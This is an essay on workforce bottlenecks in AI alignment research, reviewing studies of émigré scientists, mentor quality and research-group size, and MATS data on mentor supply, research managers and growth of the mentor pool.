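The study uses the fact that Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different fields. They began to diverge after 1936, when the Soviet authorities attacked Nikolai Luzin for publishing his best results abroad and his colleagues started publishing almost exclusively at home. By the 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone foresaw the Soviet collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind. More than a thousand Soviet mathematicians then emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. The emigrants' share of American papers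 rose to about 12 per cent in the fields where the Soviets had specialised most, and stayed below 4 per cent in the fields where the Americans had.

Borjas and Doran calculated how closely each of 29,392 American mathematicians matched the Soviet mix of papers across 63 fields. They then tested whether output fell more after 1992 for people with a closer match. Comparing each person's output before and after 1992 controls for lasting differences in ability, and comparing them with other Americans in the same year controls for changes that affected the whole profession.

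On Borjas and Doran's main measure, an American mathematician whose mix of research fields correlated perfectly with the Soviets' lost 0.13 papers a year relative to one whose mix had no correlation, or 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008. They describe this as a loss of about a third, since the average American published 6.8 papers in that period. But among Americans who supervised PhD students, the average correlation was 0.09, which implies a loss of only about 0.2 papers over the 17 years. The losses fell mainly on the minority whose fields overlapped most with the Soviets'. Between 1992 and 1999, the quarter with the most overlap published 4,015 papers a year, about a fifth fewer than the 5,062 expected from their earlier careers.

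Young mathematicians suffered most. A perfect match roughly tripled the rate at which mathematicians in the first ten years of their careers stopped publishing for good, while the increase for those with 20 years' experience was small and uncertain. Many never came back, so the losses were at least as large ten to fifteen years later.

The exposed quarter also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers that reached the most-cited tenth worldwide. This drop is larger than any decline in the quality of their work, because strong new competitors take some of the limited places in the top tenth even if everyone else's mathematics is as good as before. Exposed Americans who wrote papers with an émigré saw neither a loss nor a gain, but they were probably unusual to begin with.

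The émigrés averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times the American average. To estimate whether American mathematics as a whole grew, Borjas and Doran compared actual output with a prediction of what Americans would have published without the influx. The long-run prediction uses a different method, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
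|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,547 |
| Actual, by Americans already in the field | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Actual, by Soviet émigrés in the United States | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Difference from prediction | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers mostly replaced American papers instead of adding to them. The evidence for this is fairly strong for the 1990s. If every émigré paper had been an addition, the total would have exceeded the prediction by 371 papers a year, which is outside the margin of error. For the longer period, the margin of error runs from about 40 papers a year below the prediction to 610 above it, so the émigrés may have displaced anywhere from no American papers to as many as they wrote.

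### Why posts mattered

The most likely reason such able émigrés added so little to the total is that the number of posts barely changed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American mathematics departments that awarded PhDs rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and in the better-ranked departments it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to bring Soviet mathematicians into American mathematics, and all refused. A department that hired an émigré therefore usually had one fewer post for someone else. In 1991, an unprecedented 12 per cent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed.

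In such a system, a newcomer adds only the difference between their own work and the work of the person they displace, who may still be capable of good mathematics but no longer has a job in which to do it. Borjas and Doran also compared countries and found that jobs were only part of the explanation. The effect depended on how many émigrés a country received and on how closely its mathematicians were tied to the global market for publications. Mathematicians could lose ground to Soviet competitors who never moved to their country, because both groups competed for the same journal pages and readers.

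The study probably overstates the damage for two reasons. First, it counts papers, so Diaconis's solution to a 20-year-old problem would count the same as a routine result. Second, it compares exposed Americans with unexposed ones, who did better than predicted in the 1990s. The least exposed quarter published 1,253 papers a year, against a predicted 901. If some posts and students moved from Soviet-style subjects to American-style ones, the influx helped the comparison group, and the gap between the two groups is larger than the exposed group's loss.

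### The émigré chemists

An earlier group of refugees had the opposite effect. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics from German universities in 1933, and did the same in Austria after annexing it in 1938. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied the chemists who reached the United States. They compared American inventors' patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists, in case the fields in which Germany was strong were growing anyway.

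Patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen subjects that were already growing in America, so the economists repeated the analysis using the fields the dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. The increase was still substantial.

Moser and colleagues found that patenting rose because the émigrés attracted new researchers to their fields. The émigrés did little for the productivity of inventors already working there. The cases of the chemists and the mathematicians are therefore more alike than the headline results suggest, since in neither did the arrivals make existing specialists more productive. The difference was that American chemistry had room for more people. A chemist who became interested in an émigré's subject could work on it in a company laboratory and patent the results, without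 waiting for a professorship to open up.

The 31 per cent is a difference between fields, not an increase in total American invention. If an émigré drew a chemist from one field into another, patents would fall in the field the chemist left and rise in the one they joined, and the resulting gap would appear as a gain. The addition to American chemistry was probably smaller, though still positive if some recruits were new to research or came from less productive subjects.

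### Average and marginal newcomers

Scientific output is very unequal, which averages such as 6.8 papers per mathematician don't show. The median American in Borjas and Doran's sample published three papers between 1978 and 1991 and one between 1992 and 2008, while the most prolific published 768 in the later period. Among those who published at all from 1978 to 2008, the most common number of papers was one and the most common number of citations was zero. Some of this inequality arises because the study gives every co-author full credit for a joint paper. The sample also includes anyone who published at least once in the 1970s or 1980s, and many of them may have had jobs that left little time for research.

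The average newcomer and the marginal newcomer, the next one a programme would admit, can add very different amounts to a field. Suppose that five of every hundred applicants will each produce 50 units of useful work and the other 95 will produce one unit each. The average is 3.45 units. If a programme could identify the best five, it would admit them first, and every place after the fifth would add just one unit. If it couldn't tell applicants apart, every place would add 3.45 units on average, because each would be equally likely to go to one of the five.

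If a programme chooses at random, its fiftieth recruit should be no worse on average than its first, so poor selection is an argument for more places, provided that they cost little. MATS screens out weak applicants better than it ranks strong ones. A few extra places there would probably each add about as much as the present ones, but admitting every applicant would add less per place.

The argument weakens if each place takes a lot of mentoring. If each recruit in the example uses mentoring that would otherwise have produced three units, the average recruit adds less than half a unit overall, and nearly all recruits make the field slightly worse off. The programme would then depend on its rare successes, and it might take years to find out whether it had any.

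### Talent that never arrives

Some of the people who would have contributed most never become scientists. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a worldwide competition for school pupils. All contestants attempt the same problems, so their scores measure ability before their careers diverge. Those who excelled as teenagers were especially capable of advancing knowledge as adults. But contestants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries.

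Closing the gap would raise the low-income group's publications by about half and more than double its citations. Any scholarship could achieve at most that much, because the study measures a difference between groups, not the effect of a policy. Some contestants may have preferred medicine or business, and a count of publications misses any valuable work they did there. But the gap may also understate the lost talent, since a pupil who reaches a given score with little coaching could well be more gifted than one who reaches it after years of preparation.

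Olympiad contestants are an extreme group, so the size of the gap may not apply to ordinary applicants. Even so, the newcomers who would add the most may not be among those already applying. An applicant rejected by a top fellowship may well do research elsewhere, so admitting them mostly changes where they work. But recruiting a gifted student who would otherwise have left science adds nearly everything they go on to produce. If most alignment posts are in the United States and Europe, as one reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained, remote jobs and help with visas might bring in more such people than further advertising at the same universities.

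### Which findings carry over to alignment

Tenured posts were central to what happened to the mathematicians, but most alignment researchers don't hold them. Nonprofits and companies can create a job when they have the money and someone to fill it. An experienced researcher who took one of METR's unfilled jobs would displace nobody there, although their previous employer might lose something. A fellowship with a fixed number of places works more like a mathematics department. When MATS makes 126 offers, one more excellent applicant mostly takes a place from someone nearly as good. So the same person could add a great deal to the field or very little, depending on whether they applied to METR or MATS.

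Journals are less of an obstacle in alignment because anyone can post a paper online. But readers' time is still limited, and if too many papers appear, good work by people without a reputation could be overlooked. In mathematics, competition mostly hurt young researchers, and it probably would in alignment too if many senior machine-learning researchers arrived at once. The field could still benefit overall, at least in the short run.

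The pivot penalty probably applies to AI safety too, since unfamiliar problems are hard in any subject, but its size should depend on how different the new work is from the old. A machine-learning researcher who turns to safety can keep the same tools and much of the same literature, while a lawyer or a biologist has more to learn. The closest parallel is the pandemic, an urgent subject that suddenly attracted researchers from many fields, and even there, those who had worked on related subjects did better.

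The émigré studies provide less evidence about beginners. The Soviet mathematicians in particular were accomplished researchers, so their counterparts in alignment are professors and senior engineers who switch fields, not recent graduates on their first research project. A beginner's later output also depends on who trains them. The chemists' example is encouraging for anyone trying to recruit an eminent outsider, who may draw others into the field. But Moser and colleagues followed patents until 1970, and if alignment researchers have only a few years, they would see only the beginning of such an effect.

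## Does scarce mentoring hold back young scientists?

A field with too few mentors can look for more of them or give each one more trainees. In the worked example at the start, output rose by a third when every mentor took four newcomers instead of three, but this was on the assumption that the fourth trainee learns as much as the others. The formula also did not include the mentor's own research.

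Checking those assumptions requires knowing how much a trainee gains from a good mentor, how much trainees lose when their mentor takes on more people, and how much of the mentor's time and effort training them takes. All of this is hard to measure because good mentors attract good students, who might have done just as well with somebody else.

### The professors Germany dismissed

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studied students who lost good professors for reasons that had nothing to do with the students. The Nazi dismissals that sent the émigré chemists to America also hit mathematics, and removed "politically unreliable" professors as well as Jewish ones. By the end of 1934, 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, or 18 per cent, had lost their posts. They had produced 47 per cent of the profession's output, with papers weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians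 and the University of Berlin five of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated, so they could not keep supervising their students unofficially. Departments took years to replace them, partly because the states did not want to pay a successor's salary on top of a pension.

Waldinger had records of 690 people who received mathematics doctorates from German universities between 1923 and 1938. The exposed students were those whose department had lost professors and who finished after the dismissals. Waldinger made the same kind of before-and-after comparison as Borjas and Doran. The comparison group was students who finished in the same years at departments without dismissals. Waldinger measured a department's quality by the average citations to papers its professors had published from 1925 to 1932, and used only the changes in quality that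 the dismissals had caused.

The table gives the estimated effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely quality varied.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
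| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at a little over half the average. Good professors selecting good students is unlikely to explain this, because students had chosen their departments without knowing who would be dismissed. The data included few Jewish students, and leaving them out did not change the results. Selection could still have occurred later, because German mathematics students changed university about once on average, and some able ones may have left a department that had lost professors before finishing.

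The estimate may also include harms other than poorer teaching. Some students lost their supervisor halfway through a dissertation, which is probably worse than having a weaker supervisor from the start. They also lost someone who could recommend them for jobs. Still, general turmoil in the affected departments does not seem to explain the result. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of local colleagues had no effect on professors' output. Established scientists had collaborators elsewhere, while students depended on the professors in their department.

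### Crowding in the same departments

The dismissals also left more students for each remaining professor. Waldinger could separate this from the loss of faculty quality because the two did not always go together. Aachen's technical university lost three of its seven mathematicians, but they had been less cited than their colleagues, so average quality rose while the department became more crowded. Waldinger told Times Higher Education (*A lesson from history*, 2010) that the higher ratio of students to teachers did not explain the damage to students' careers. He concluded that governments should set up large doctoral programmes at a few very good universities.

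That advice goes further than the evidence on crowding. The ratio in *Quality Matters* counts everyone who was studying mathematics in a department. Only about 8 per cent of them went on to a doctorate, and most were going to be schoolteachers. The ratio therefore reflects crowding in lectures more than the number of doctoral students per supervisor. About 43 people a year received doctorates, and a dissertation took around three years, so the country had roughly 130 doctoral students at a time for its 224 professors. Even if only the 117 professors with chairs supervised anyone, they had about one student each. The German case is strong evidence that a mentor's quality matters, but it provides almost no evidence about the difference between having five trainees and having ten.

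### Scientists and buildings

The dismissals harmed departments as well as students. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared them with the bombing of universities during the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment. Departments recovered from the physical damage, but the loss of scientists had a lasting effect. Losing the most eminent scientists did the most harm.

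Students' choice of mentor doesn't bias this result, since the study measures the output of whole departments. But the result doesn't measure the effect of mentoring alone, because some of the lost output is work that the dismissed scientists would have done themselves. The persistence of the decline is more informative. The dismissed scientists would have retired eventually, so a lasting decline suggests that their departments failed to train or attract successors of the same standard.

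Expensive equipment matters more to science now than it did in the 1930s. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, describes a later study of laboratory fires, floods and explosions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and lasting drop in output. A laboratory can evidently be as hard to replace as a person if no equivalent is for sale.

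### Large groups and small groups

Evidence about the number of trainees per mentor comes mainly from career records. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) linked a database of publications to a website where scientists record who trained whom. Their data cover 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They defined a trainee's group as everyone the same mentor trained within five years of that trainee's graduation. In each year, they counted the largest quarter of groups as big and the smallest quarter as small. A trainee "survived" in academia if they trained at least one person within 25 years.

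Trainees from big groups were much less likely to stay in academia. In physics in 1990, 61 per cent of those from small groups stayed, compared with 33 per cent from big ones, according to Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave*. But those who stayed from big groups later trained more people and collected more citations a year than those from small groups. Chemists who stayed from big groups had once appeared in the most-cited 5 per cent about 35 per cent more often than chance would predict, but this advantage had shrunk to 16 per cent by the early 1990s. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*, a version of the study published in 2025, drew on more than 1.5 million researchers and reached the same conclusion, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival*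 (2025).

Selection could easily explain the survivors' success. Suppose two groups start with the same mix of 100 students, ranked by ability from 1 (weakest) to 100 (strongest). If one group keeps its best 61 and the other its best 33, the average rank of those who remain is 70 in the first group and 84 in the second, even if neither group taught its students anything. When Xing and colleagues counted all trainees, including those who left, the advantage of big groups mostly disappeared. Trainees from small groups then had more citations on average in all three fields, and the only remaining advantage of big groups was that their chemistry trainees went on to train more people.

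The lower survival rate is harder to explain in this way. If the best students choose the big, famous groups, they ought to survive more often, not less. The gap also remained when the study compared trainees who had similar early publications and similar mentors. But some trainees may have joined big laboratories because they wanted jobs in industry, and the main definition counts a chemist who runs a company laboratory as a dropout. (A definition based on continued publishing gave similar results, though people in industry often publish little.)

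Missing records on the website could also create some of the gap. Volunteers enter the records, and they are more likely to remember a student who became a professor than one who left academia. A mentor whose departed students are missing will appear to have a smaller group and a higher survival rate than they really had. The study acknowledges that relationships are missing and argues that its controls reduce the problem, but the controls probably don't eliminate it.

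The paper's explanation for the gap is that trainees compete for their mentor's attention. In big groups, trainees who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who left, but in small groups there was no noticeable difference. Trainees whose mentors published a lot were also less likely to survive. These results fit the idea that busy mentors neglect some of their trainees, but mentors may also choose to write papers with trainees who already look promising.

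A reform of American doctoral programmes offers some independent evidence. Over ten years from 1991, a foundation gave 51 departments at ten universities more than $80 million to improve graduate education. *Program Design and Student Outcomes in Graduate Education* compared them with departments that received nothing, and found that somewhat fewer students dropped out of the funded departments and that those who finished did so a little sooner. Smaller entering classes explain part of the improvement, but the departments also gave students more money and admitted better ones, so selection explains some of it too.

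### What trainees learn from a good mentor

If a mentor mainly taught facts and techniques, courses and written guides could replace much of the mentoring. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, looked for benefits of mentoring that are harder to write down. According to *What does a great mentor actually give you?* (2026), a summary of the study, they used records of nearly 40,000 scientists and more than a million papers. They compared people whose mentors would later win a scientific prize with people whose mentors had similar records but never won. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* reports that having a future prizewinner as a mentor was associated with a two- to fourfold increase in the chance of a prize or a comparable honour.

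The most successful protégés did not continue working on their mentor's topics. *Exaptation* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 500,000 mentees and also found that exceptional ones tended to move away from their mentors' work. Perhaps the mentors had passed on an ability to choose problems, which alignment researchers call research taste. Mentoring would then improve the directions people work on, raising D in the formula, as well as increase the number of people who can work. But very able scientists may simply find it easier to work independently of their mentors.

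Selection is a serious problem for the prizewinner result too. Matching mentors on their publications helps, but a sharp student who talks to two professors can often tell which has the better ideas years before a prize committee can. Winners may also help their former students win prizes. Roberta Sinatra, who worked on the group-size study, praised the controls but told Chemistry World that the data leave out protégés who never published or who left science early. A demanding mentor with a few brilliant successes and many dropouts would look very good in such data.

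### Young mentors and old ones

Great mentors may not be equally good throughout their careers. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) studied mathematicians and measured a protégé's success by how many students they later trained. Protégés of mentors who trained few people later trained 37 per cent more students than expected. Among mentors who trained many, protégés from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29 per cent more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer.

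If star professors picked the most promising students, we would expect the opposite pattern, since professors are usually best known late in their careers. But a famous professor may also accept weaker students, or retire before their last students need help finding a job. Amaral suggested in The Scientist's *New scientists, better mentors?* that older mentors may remember less well what it was like to start out. Others quoted in the article doubted that the number of students someone trains is a good measure of mentoring.

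The result may not apply outside mathematics. In the group-size study, trainees of more senior mentors were slightly more likely to survive in academia in chemistry and neuroscience, and slightly less likely in physics. There is also no good evidence that mentors must be old. The mathematicians whom German universities dismissed were 43 on average, compared with 50 for those who stayed, and their students suffered badly from losing them.

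### What trainees cost their mentors

Trainees seem to have helped their mentors' research in mathematics, although mentors who turn trainees away often do so to protect their own research. After China opened to the world in 1978, American universities began to receive Chinese doctoral students, who were especially likely to work with advisers of Chinese heritage. Borjas, Doran and Shen (2018), in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*, found that these advisers became more productive. Mathematics programmes did not grow much, so other advisers had fewer students and their output fell, almost exactly offsetting the gains.

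Selection is a weak explanation for this, because neither the date of China's opening nor an adviser's ancestry depended on how good the adviser was. The advisers also seem to have gained from having more students, not more talented ones, because in their later careers the Chinese students published about as much as their American classmates, and their work was of similar quality.

The average doctoral student in mathematics added to the adviser's output, though some of the gain may be the student's own work, published with the adviser as co-author. Moving students from one adviser to another did not increase total output. A fellow who stays for a few months also differs from a doctoral student who stays for years. Most of a mentor's effort comes early, when the trainee knows little, and a short fellowship may end about when the trainee becomes useful.

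Adding trainees also stops helping beyond a certain group size. *Lab size study stirs debate*, in The Scientist, describes a study of biology laboratories in which the number of papers rose steadily with group size. When the researchers took citations and the standing of journals into account, the benefit levelled off at between 10 and 15 members.

### Giving each mentor more trainees

Together, the studies suggest that mentors can take on more trainees, but that the gain will be smaller than the formula implies. By a rough calculation from the 1990 physics figures, a mentor who trains three people over ten years, with a survival rate of 61 per cent, produces 1.8 researchers, while one who trains six, with a survival rate of 33 per cent, produces 2.0. If crowding caused the whole difference in survival, the three extra trainees would add only about 0.2 researchers. If half the difference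 came from selection and missing records, the survival rate for six trainees would be 47 per cent, and the extra three would add one researcher. With no crowding effect, they would add 1.8. Real groups varied in size, so these figures only illustrate the range, which runs from almost no gain to a doubling of the mentor's output.

The calculation also shows why mentors and trainees may disagree about group size. A larger group can produce more researchers per mentor even though each trainee is less likely to become a researcher. That trade-off might be reasonable in a field with few mentors and many applicants, especially as applicants without a place may get no mentoring at all. None of these studies can show how much better limited mentoring is than none, because everyone in them had a mentor.

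Which mentors take the extra trainees probably matters more than the average number per mentor. Waldinger's results favour sending trainees to the best researchers, but in the group-size study the trainees of the most productive mentors were among the most likely to leave. Sharing supervision may reduce this problem. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, and found that doctoral students did better with several supervisors than with one. Students whose supervisors came from very different areas were more likely both to train many people later and to train none. Selection could explain some of the benefit, since ambitious students may be more likely to seek a second supervisor. NERDS, Sinatra's own research group in Copenhagen, has chosen a similar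 arrangement, with a fairly big group and several mentors, none of them too busy.

A programme that wants to take more trainees could therefore pair an eminent researcher, who helps choose the problem, with a younger one who has time to meet the trainee every week. This would take less of the eminent researchers' time than doubling their number of trainees, and there are usually more researchers who can supervise weekly than who can help choose the problem.

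## Are there too few mentors in alignment research?

The main evidence that alignment research is short of mentors comes from 23 interviews MATS held in late 2025. The interviewees were mostly founders, hiring managers and team or programme leads at AI companies, safety nonprofits and start-ups, think tanks, government bodies and funders. MATS concluded that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, so an organisation may have money for more staff but nobody with time to supervise them.

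When supervision is scarce, employers prefer researchers who need little of it. Suppose a research lead can spare ten hours a week for other people's projects, and that a beginner needs five of those hours while an experienced researcher needs one. The lead can then supervise either two beginners or ten experienced researchers, so the employer may sensibly leave a post empty for months rather than give it to a promising beginner. A bad hire also takes up supervision time that a better one could have used. That helps explain why employers told MATS that they rely on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague whose judgement they know. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely praise their students.

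Job advertisements fit this account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 posts that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Some 46 per cent had a senior title, and only 6 per cent, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers. But the sample is small and leaves out the leading AI companies, and employers may want senior people to do research rather than to supervise others.

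### How much the interviews prove

MATS describes its findings as impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees made each point. One person conducted the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and because it runs a mentoring programme, it benefits if mentoring looks important. But MATS also trains junior researchers, so it gains little from reporting that the field already has more of them than it can absorb.

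Supervision wasn't the limit everywhere, even among the organisations MATS chose. Some of the larger ones had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them.

Another survey produced a different list of shortages. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that people running leading organisations had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. Senior research supervisors weren't on the list, but Barnes was writing for job hunters and may have left out profiles that few of them could fit. The survey also covered policy, not just research. The two results may describe the same problem, since a good chief of staff takes over management work that would otherwise fall to a research lead.

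### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

After an earlier round of 31 interviews in 2024, MATS began sorting researchers into three types. An iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to plan the next experiment, often within a direction that somebody else started. A connector links theory to experiments and can open up new directions. An amplifier knows enough to do research but is better at managing people and projects, or at communicating. Few people fit one type exactly, and one critic of MATS doubts that the types capture much that matters.

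The table compares what employers told MATS Research in 2024 with what they told MATS in late 2025.

| Type | Demand in 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | Highest at most kinds of organisation | Still highest, but employers want better research taste |
| Connectors | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
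| Amplifiers | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing |

The expected rise in demand for connectors depends on AI taking over routine experiments. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, and its interviewees made conflicting predictions at the time. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

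The demand for amplifiers has more to do with mentoring. In 2024, some interviewees wanted 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. MATS Research estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. That spring, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. It wanted people who had managed researchers or engineers and were enthusiastic about its research. MATS Research predicted that if the shortage became serious, Anthropic would make the job less demanding, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads. Some of the shortage of mentors is therefore a shortage of people who can both manage people and lead research.

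MATS Research began the 2024 interviews to test the common claim that AI safety is limited mainly by a lack of research leadership. It found that the claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations. The smallest ones were generally short of money but had plenty of ideas from their founders.

### More mentors than places

MATS's records seem to contradict its interviews. It accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent of those who applied for winter 2026. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS planned to admit 80 fellows. One reader, who had assumed that senior researchers were too busy to mentor, was astonished by the number of applications. The next programme received 115 mentor applications.

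MATS has also added mentors faster than fellows.

| Programme | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 | 63 | 2.7 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | about 100 | about 120 | 1.2 |

The number of fellows per mentor at MATS has fallen by more than half, whereas one would expect it to rise if MATS were desperately short of mentors. Some mentors share fellows, so the ratio somewhat understates how many fellows each mentor works with.

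Money was a tighter limit than mentors in at least one of these programmes. In winter 2023–24, most of the mentors MATS had chosen wanted more fellows than it could afford. This was after MATS had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more fellows than the old rate would have.

Still, a low acceptance rate is as poor a measure of the supply of good mentors as it is of good applicants. Some of the people MATS rejects may be bad mentors, so interpreting the rate requires knowing how MATS chooses.

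### How MATS chooses mentors

For winter 2024–25, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited 30 and found 12 who were available. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations. Each adviser mainly rated mentor applicants in their own area, giving each an overall score from 1 to 10 and a suggested number of fellows. The median applicant received four ratings. MATS accepted nearly everyone with an average of at least 7, and some with averages between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research directions. It then allocated fellows to mentors, using feedback from earlier fellows where a mentor had taken part before.

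MATS set the cut-offs partly to fill its 80 places, so they don't mark the point at which someone becomes able to mentor. With money for 160 fellows, it could have accepted people with lower scores. The scores also reflect what the advisers think of an applicant's research, not just their supervision. MATS accepted 11 of the 18 applicants who worked on overseeing and controlling AI systems, but only 7 of the 24 who worked on interpretability, which it had already decided took up too much of the programme. Some of those it rejected may be good supervisors of work that MATS wanted less of.

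Outsiders can't easily check these judgements. One reader complained that statistics about anonymous advisers gave no real grounds for trusting them, and MATS later named 10 of the 12.

### Scarce hours

Willing mentors are therefore plentiful, at least for a programme that pays the fellows and finds them somewhere to work. The most sought-after mentors are harder to get. Some of the mentors accepted for winter 2024–25 took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and called on its waiting list, but still ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80. In 2026 it advertised for someone to run mentor selection, and the advert, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, lists "sourcing and headhunting promising mentors" among the duties. MATS turns away most of the mentors who volunteer, so it presumably headhunts because it thinks better ones aren't applying.

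Mentors may not have time to take on more fellows. In the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, the median fellow got two hours a week of a mentor's time. When MATS asked mentors about taking one more fellow, 95 per cent said that it would slow their own projects, while only 20 per cent said that it would take time from their other fellows. According to the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, the mentors that alumni found least useful generally had very little time for them or less experience of mentoring.

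The shortage may also be worse in theoretical research than in empirical research. Among the applicants whom mentors ranked in summer 2026, MATS made offers to 36 of the 75 interested in theory and 107 of the 147 interested in empirical research. Applicants could choose several areas, so the groups overlap.

The employers' complaint can still be right, because supervising an employee is a different job from mentoring a fellow. A mentor advises someone for ten or twelve weeks on a project that can fail without much harm, while a research lead has to be on the staff, is responsible for an employee's work for years, and often has to fit that work into a larger plan. A university researcher who would take two fellows each summer doesn't help a company that needs someone to run a team of six. MATS's applications show that the field has unused capacity for introducing people to research, but employers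 can't easily turn that capacity into permanent posts.

### What mentors gain

Mentoring takes time, but mentors also benefit from it. In the winter 2023–24 survey, the benefits they reported most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, and advancing AI safety or their own projects. Far fewer mentors, however, said the programme had advanced their particular line of research than had hoped it would. MATS attributed this gap to first-time mentors, who had high expectations but only ten weeks.

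The experience mentors gain may benefit the field more than the research does. On average, mentors estimated that the programme had improved their mentoring by 18 per cent. One expected to take two or three interns the following summer instead of one or two, and estimated that the programme had brought this forward by three to six months. Sixteen of the 23 mentors were new to MATS, so the programme was training supervisors as well as fellows.

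### Research managers

A research manager handles much of the planning and support that would otherwise fall to the mentor. At MATS, the manager meets each fellow every week to ask how the project is going, what is holding it up and whether the fellow has any feedback for the mentor. The mentor then gets a written summary. These meetings can reveal problems that fellows hide from their mentors because a mentor's opinion affects whether a fellow can stay on.

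In the winter 2023–24 programme, the median fellow and the median mentor each thought they had achieved about 10 per cent more because of their manager. The 15 or so mentors who answered reported saving 130 hours in total over the ten weeks. At two hours a week per fellow, that time would be enough to supervise six or seven more fellows, about a tenth of the cohort.

MATS also asked fellows and mentors how large a grant they would have accepted in place of research management. Fellows' answers totaled about $96,000 and mentors' about $88,000. MATS has advertised research management jobs at $48 to $82 an hour, so the combined $184,000 would pay between five and ten full-time managers for ten weeks. The answers may be too high, however, because nobody had to spend the money and people tend to be generous about colleagues who have just helped them.

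Research managers wouldn't save mentors much time if they were as scarce as mentors. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck, because people who care about AI safety mostly want to do research themselves. It suggests that project managers and executive coaches could do the job, and that great research managers often don't need to be great researchers. But the post mainly reports a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, so it isn't independent of the interviews. MATS's mentors placed more weight on experience, and 40 per cent of those with a manager suggested that the manager could have done more research.

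Junior researchers may be another source of help for mentors. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* draws on the experience of managing six research groups on one fellowship. It argues that a researcher without a full-time job may gain more from three months of this kind of contract work than from three months of independent research. If so, some people now waiting for posts could take on this work and free up mentors' time.

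### How fast can the pool of mentors grow?

The worked example at the start held the number of mentors fixed, but some fellows become mentors later. Let M(t) be the number of mentors in year t. Each year a share a of them leaves and each mentor trains s fellows. After L more years, a share p of those fellows become mentors. Then:

M(t + 1) = (1 − a) × M(t) + p × s × M(t − L)

If the pool grows by the same factor g every year, M(t + 1) equals g × M(t), and M(t − L) equals M(t) × g^(−L). Dividing through by M(t) gives:

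g = (1 − a) + p × s × g^(−L)

Suppose that 5 per cent of mentors leave each year, each mentor trains two fellows a year, and 10 per cent of fellows become mentors after three years. The pool of mentors would then grow by about 10 per cent a year. At that rate, the pool three years ago was about 75 per cent of its current size (1 divided by 1.10 cubed). Each mentor in that earlier pool produced 0.2 new mentors, so about 15 per cent of the current pool's size joins each year while 5 per cent leaves.

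These inputs are guesses, and all the figures in the table are illustrative.

| Change, from a = 5%, s = 2, p = 10%, L = 3 | Growth a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7 |
| Fellows become mentors after one year (L = 1) | 13% | 6 |
| No mentor ever leaves (a = 0) | 14% | 5 |
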